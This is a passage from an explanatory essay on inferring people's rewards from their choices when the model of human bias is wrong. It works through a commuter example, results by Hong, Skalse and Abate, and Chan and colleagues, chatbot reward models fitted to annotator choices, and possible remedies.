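The strength of this guarantee depends on c. Suppose the only unknown is the motorway's advantage to the commuter, and β = 1. The curvature is then p(1 − p), where p is her probability of taking the motorway, and c is the smallest curvature over all the advantages the researcher considers. If he considers advantages of up to 3 units either way, 2 ÷ c is about 44. If he considers up to 10, it is about 44,000. The commuter almost always takes the motorway whether its advantage is 9 or 10, so a very small modelling error can move the estimate a long way.

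Hong and colleagues also bound the modelling error that comes from a wrong discount factor:

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in γ ÷ ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − true γ))

Skalse and Abate found no guarantee for such mistakes. Hong and colleagues get one by assuming that the data determine the reward parameters uniquely, which excludes pairs like the two café rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that two rewards can have similar parameters and opposite rankings. The bound can also be too loose to exclude anything. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, it allows a relative entropy of 640.

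The experimental results are more encouraging than the constants. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a distant goal of unknown but higher value, with lava on the way. Their moves went astray 30% of the time. Some underestimated that risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the modelling error.

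Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They inferred the pad's position using a series of models between a near-optimal pilot and the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

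That result supports work on better models, but the test was fairly easy because it involved inferring a single number, and each intermediate model was a blend that already contained some of the right answer. A psychologist who adds one true bias to a model and leaves out another can't count on such steady progress.

### Short-sighted people

The hurried and thrifty hypotheses can also show what happens if we ignore short-sightedness, a common bias. The commuter is in fact hurried, but she pays the toll at the start of the trip and saves the minutes later, so she gives those minutes only a quarter of their true weight. The motorway then looks 0.5 units worse to her than the back road, and she takes the motorway on 38% of mornings. A thrifty commuter with the same bias would take it on 15%.

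Suppose she takes it on four mornings out of ten. For comparison, a far-sighted hurried commuter would take it on about seven.

| Commuter | Model the researcher uses | P(hurried) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, 7 motorway trips | Noisy rationality | .98 | 0.02 |
| Short-sighted, 4 motorway trips | Noisy rationality with short-sightedness | .87 | 0.14 |
| Short-sighted, 4 motorway trips | Noisy rationality | .12 | 2.13 |
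| Either | None (keeps the prior) | .50 | 0.69 |

Her short-sightedness does little harm to the researcher's inference if he knows about it. If he doesn't, he would do better to ignore her trips altogether. More data then makes his inference worse. After a hundred mornings with her choices in the same proportions, he would give odds of nearly 500 million to one against the truth.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control. They used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A Bayesian program inferred each person's reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour. When the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, its inference could be less accurate than its prior. This wrong assumption reduced accuracy by much more than accuracy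 varied between correctly modelled biases.

In one of their examples, a grid has two rewards, one near and one far. A person who plans only four steps ahead doesn't consider the far reward and heads for the near one. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one, although the person never compared them.

Short-sighted planning can even help reward inference when the model accounts for it correctly. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and its driver had one of four possible rewards. The program was given the number of steps the driver planned ahead.

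| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | .50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | .44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | .25 |

Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives .25, so the most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing about her reward, because she merged in much the same way whatever it was. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so their rewards were easier to infer from their behaviour. Using the wrong model made reward inference much worse in this simulation too.

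The model of a person's bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a program given the type of bias but not its degree still inferred rewards better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a program that swapped two forms of short-sightedness, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor. But the people in these tests were simulated, and each had only one bias. Real people have several at once, and nobody knows their true rewards well enough to run the same comparison.

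### Reward models for chatbots

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they fit scores to annotators' choices. A wrong β is harmless only if it is wrong by the same factor for every choice. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows β to depend on the person's whole reward function, but not on the particular choice she faces.

Suppose annotators read short answers carefully, with β = 2, and skim long ones, with β = 0.5. They compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones. A developer who assumes β = 1 throughout will double every gap between short answers and halve every gap between long ones. An update to the chatbot then improves its short answers by 0.4 and makes its long answers worse by 1. If both kinds are equally common, the update is harmful overall, but the developer adopts it because the fitted scores show a gain of 0.8 and a loss of only 0.5.

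A systematic bias can also change which answer the inferred reward ranks first. If annotators choose as if the longer of two answers were 0.5 units better than it is, a long answer that is really 0.3 units worse will win 55% of the time. Hiring more annotators with the same bias makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. Near-copies among the answers are another source of error.

### Remedies and their costs

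One response is to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. According to Chan and colleagues, the method also improved very little on assuming noisy rationality, which Shah's team attributed to the brittleness of their neural network. Better networks may fix that, but they can't remove the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. The program still needs some assumption that connects behaviour with wants, such as that people get most things right or that they make the same kind of error in every task.

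A more modest response is to keep several models of choice and use the data to weigh them against each other. Suppose the researcher who saw four motorway trips in ten starts by giving equal weight to a far-sighted and a short-sighted version of noisy rationality. His probability that the commuter is hurried is then .57, instead of .12 with the far-sighted version alone. After a hundred mornings with the same proportion of motorway trips, it rises to about .98. This approach needs more computing and gives a vaguer answer while data are scarce.

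But this recovery depends on allowing only two exact lists of weights. A far-sighted commuter to whom the motorway really is 0.5 units worse would make the same choices as the short-sighted one, and observing more mornings on these two roads would not tell them apart. The researcher would have to change something that affects the two differently, for example by collecting the toll at the end of the month. A short-sighted commuter would then use the motorway much more, while the delay should make little difference to a far-sighted one.

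Researchers can also calibrate a model on tasks where they know the reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their grid game. Knowing the reward lets them infer the planner from people's behavior, which they can't do when both are unknown. But they must then assume that people make the same errors in the game as in life, and β transfers poorly between tasks. Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that learning from a game that someone is short-sighted may be useful even if the game misestimates how short-sighted they are.

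Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully before using them, combining behaviour with other sources of data, and choosing actions with methods that allow for errors in the reward. For a navigation program, that could mean asking the commuter whether she is hurried when the evidence is weak. If the probability that she is hurried is .57, her expected reward is −4.57 on the motorway and −4.71 on the back road, so the program has little reason to prefer either. If it asked and she answered truthfully, her expected reward would rise to −4.14. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the annoyance lowers her reward by less than 0.43 units.

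Even this calculation adds up rewards under two hypotheses as though they had the same units, and we can't check this from her choices. If we double the thrifty commuter's weights and halve her β, every prediction about her behaviour stays the same. But the averages become −6.29 for the motorway and −6.00 for the back road, so the program's best guess switches to the back road.
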